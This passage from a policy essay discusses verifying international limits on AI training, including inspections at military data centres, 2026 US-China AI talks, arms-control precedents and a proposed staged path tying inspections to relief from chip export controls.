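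Breaking the limit once would not produce superintelligence, since dozens of models had already passed it by 2025. A state would probably need much longer to build a model more capable than anyone else's. Even so, the authority could not rely on a penalty that takes months to agree. Members would have to decide in advance how to respond if a state expels inspectors, for example by immediately stopping its chip deliveries and cloud services.

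### Military data centres

Military sites are the hardest places to verify compliance, for three reasons. The computing may be secret, because it could reveal war plans, weapon designs or what an intelligence service has intercepted. A state that wanted to cheat would probably do it where it already kept foreigners out. Chips used to analyse satellite photographs could also be used later to train a forbidden model.

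Exempting all military sites would defeat a strict treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces may not want any monitoring, but would still require proof that military chips are not training dangerous AI. At sensitive sites, they propose more automatic measurements and fewer foreign inspectors. They concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

Arms control precedents show that secrecy does not always prevent inspection. The START I treaty of 1991 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside certain factories and weighed, and sometimes X-rayed, the vehicles that left. Missiles are much easier to check this way than AI, since inspectors only need to count them.

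Four partial arrangements could narrow the gap:

| Arrangement | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the gate | how many chips the armed forces have | what the chips compute |
| Measuring power and heat from outside | whether the site is larger or busier than declared | a small forbidden run among other work |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | that large-scale training would be inefficient | small runs, and methods that need little communication |
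| A fixed quota of unmonitored chips | that any secret run would be slow, if the count is right | everything done within the quota |

The quota is the most practical option because the armed forces would have to reveal a number but nothing about their work. Its safety depends on the threshold for forbidden training runs. A quota of 1,000 H100s would suit Belfield's plan, but under the MIRI draft it would allow enough computing for a forbidden run about every 12 days. The quota would also have to shrink as training methods improved, and armed forces rarely give up equipment willingly.

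Nuclear inspection already has an exemption of this kind. A country may take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine if it agrees special arrangements with the IAEA. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the agency about these arrangements. States could treat a military data centre in the same way, declaring it and agreeing a limit on its size but keeping its work secret.

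### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China began serious talks on AI in 2026, but these have covered none of the authority's main powers. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to the channel at the White House later that month.

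According to the Straits Times article *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent expected the next meeting to advance a regular dialogue in which the two sides would also compare how they test advanced models before release. Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was not public who staffed the channel or how an alert would be handled.

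The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief summary by a news aggregator. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This promise is welcome, but nobody can verify compliance with it by counting chips.

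The dispute over chips continued. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the unresolved issues. The United States tightened its rules around the time of the meeting, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new limits could threaten the improvement in relations.

So the two governments have a way to warn each other, but no agreed limits, declarations or inspections. The channel is still worth having, because a government that sees strange behaviour in a rival's AI system might mistake an accident for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

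### Rival institutions and legal proposals

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American government prefers direct talks with China and technology deals with individual countries. China also wants direct talks, but it is building institutions such as WAICO as well.

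Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July policy dialogue, describes the US and China as moving further apart. Mbachu's *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (2026) contrasts a market-led American approach with a Chinese one based on open models. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) argues that the American retreat from alliances left a gap that China was happy to fill.

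This rivalry makes a single authority less likely, because each country would have to accept a body it did not design. It also gives smaller states some bargaining power while both sides want their support. A practical compromise would leave training and access to WAICO and the UN, and give inspections to a separate body that the two powers create together.

Lawyers have begun to work on the rules such a body might apply. Koh and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Just Security, 2026) that international legal work is urgent, given technology leaders' own warnings. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

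That is plausible for the large companies, which have known sites, staff and records, but much less so for a secret government project. Independent audits could still start before countries agreed on votes or vetoes, because each country could require them under its own law and share the results.

### Does rapid progress need a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The history of arms control partly supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Governments also agreed to give the IAEA wider inspection rights after Iraq was found in 1991 to have hidden a weapons programme from it, but this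 took until 1997.

But a crisis does not guarantee agreement. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of atomic bombs obvious, yet the 1946 plan stalled within 17 months. States have also reached agreements without a crisis. The naval powers agreed to scrap warships in 1922 largely because an arms race was expensive, and the IAEA began with an offer of civilian technology.

The 2026 talks are a more recent test of whether states will act before a disaster. No AI catastrophe preceded them, but fear of one put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That fear led to an alert channel but no limits. Chatham House is therefore probably right that states won't accept intrusive inspections or caps on training until a disaster happens, but they can take less demanding steps without one.

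Waiting for a crisis would also be risky. If the crisis were the release of a dangerous open-weight model, the authority would be created too late to control the copies. A disaster could make cooperation harder, too. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the US and China as each seeing the other as the problem, so an accident with a Chinese model might lead to new sanctions instead of a treaty. Governments would be more likely to use a crisis well if they already had a draft agreement, trained inspectors and a working communication channel.

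### A staged start

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their treaty. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. Trials of inspection methods would follow, and finally binding limits.

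These stages do not include any relief from export controls, which is what China wants most. A sequence with a better chance would pay each side as it went along:

| Stage | What states do | What the United States gains | What China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary reports | share testing methods and warn of serious incidents | warning of accidents with Chinese models | warning of accidents with American models, and equal standing |
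| 2. Declarations | exchange confidential lists of large data centres and announce the largest training runs | a better count of Chinese compute | notice of American training runs |
| 3. Trial inspections | admit visitors to a few civilian sites and register new chips | evidence that exported chips stay where they should | a fixed supply of American chips for sites that pass |
| 4. Regular inspections | open all large civilian sites and accept challenge inspections | a much better chance of finding a secret project | lasting relief from most chip controls, and inspectors at American sites |
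| 5. Binding limits | cap training and accept partial checks at military sites | assurance that China will not overtake it | assurance that the United States will not pull away |

Both countries gain enough from voluntary reports to continue, because these cost almost nothing. They have already started on this stage.

Declarations would probably satisfy the United States but not China. Estimates of Chinese compute are uncertain, so the American government would learn a lot. China would learn less because outsiders already know a good deal about the largest American sites, and China might also have to admit to holding smuggled chips. The two governments should therefore negotiate declarations and trial inspections as one package, with an amnesty for chips that China declares. If the talks exclude export controls, the process will probably stop at this stage.

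Trial inspections are the first stage at which China gains enough to continue. The United States could limit its risk by releasing chips in instalments. If it sold 10,000 H100s after each successful round of visits, one instalment would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. China would keep the chips it already had if it refused further visits, but it would receive no more, and it could end the visits if the United States stopped deliveries. This would avoid the problem of 1946, because neither side would have to make its largest concession first.

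Other countries gain little from the first two stages, since they have few large data centres to report or protect. They would have a reason to join at the third if the authority offered them guaranteed compute and a vote on the rules for access. Without that, some could host companies that want to avoid inspection.

Both powers would have reason to continue regular inspections as long as chips remained scarce in China. After that, China would need another reason to stay, such as being allowed to send its own inspectors into American data centres. The American government would have to persuade Congress to allow this, and a formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. An informal deal would be easier to make, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran.

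No supply of chips would compensate a country for accepting binding limits if it expected to win the race. Each side would have to believe that an uncontrolled race was more dangerous than a draw. Neither government has acted as if it believes that, but four earlier stages would give each years of evidence about whether the other keeps its commitments.
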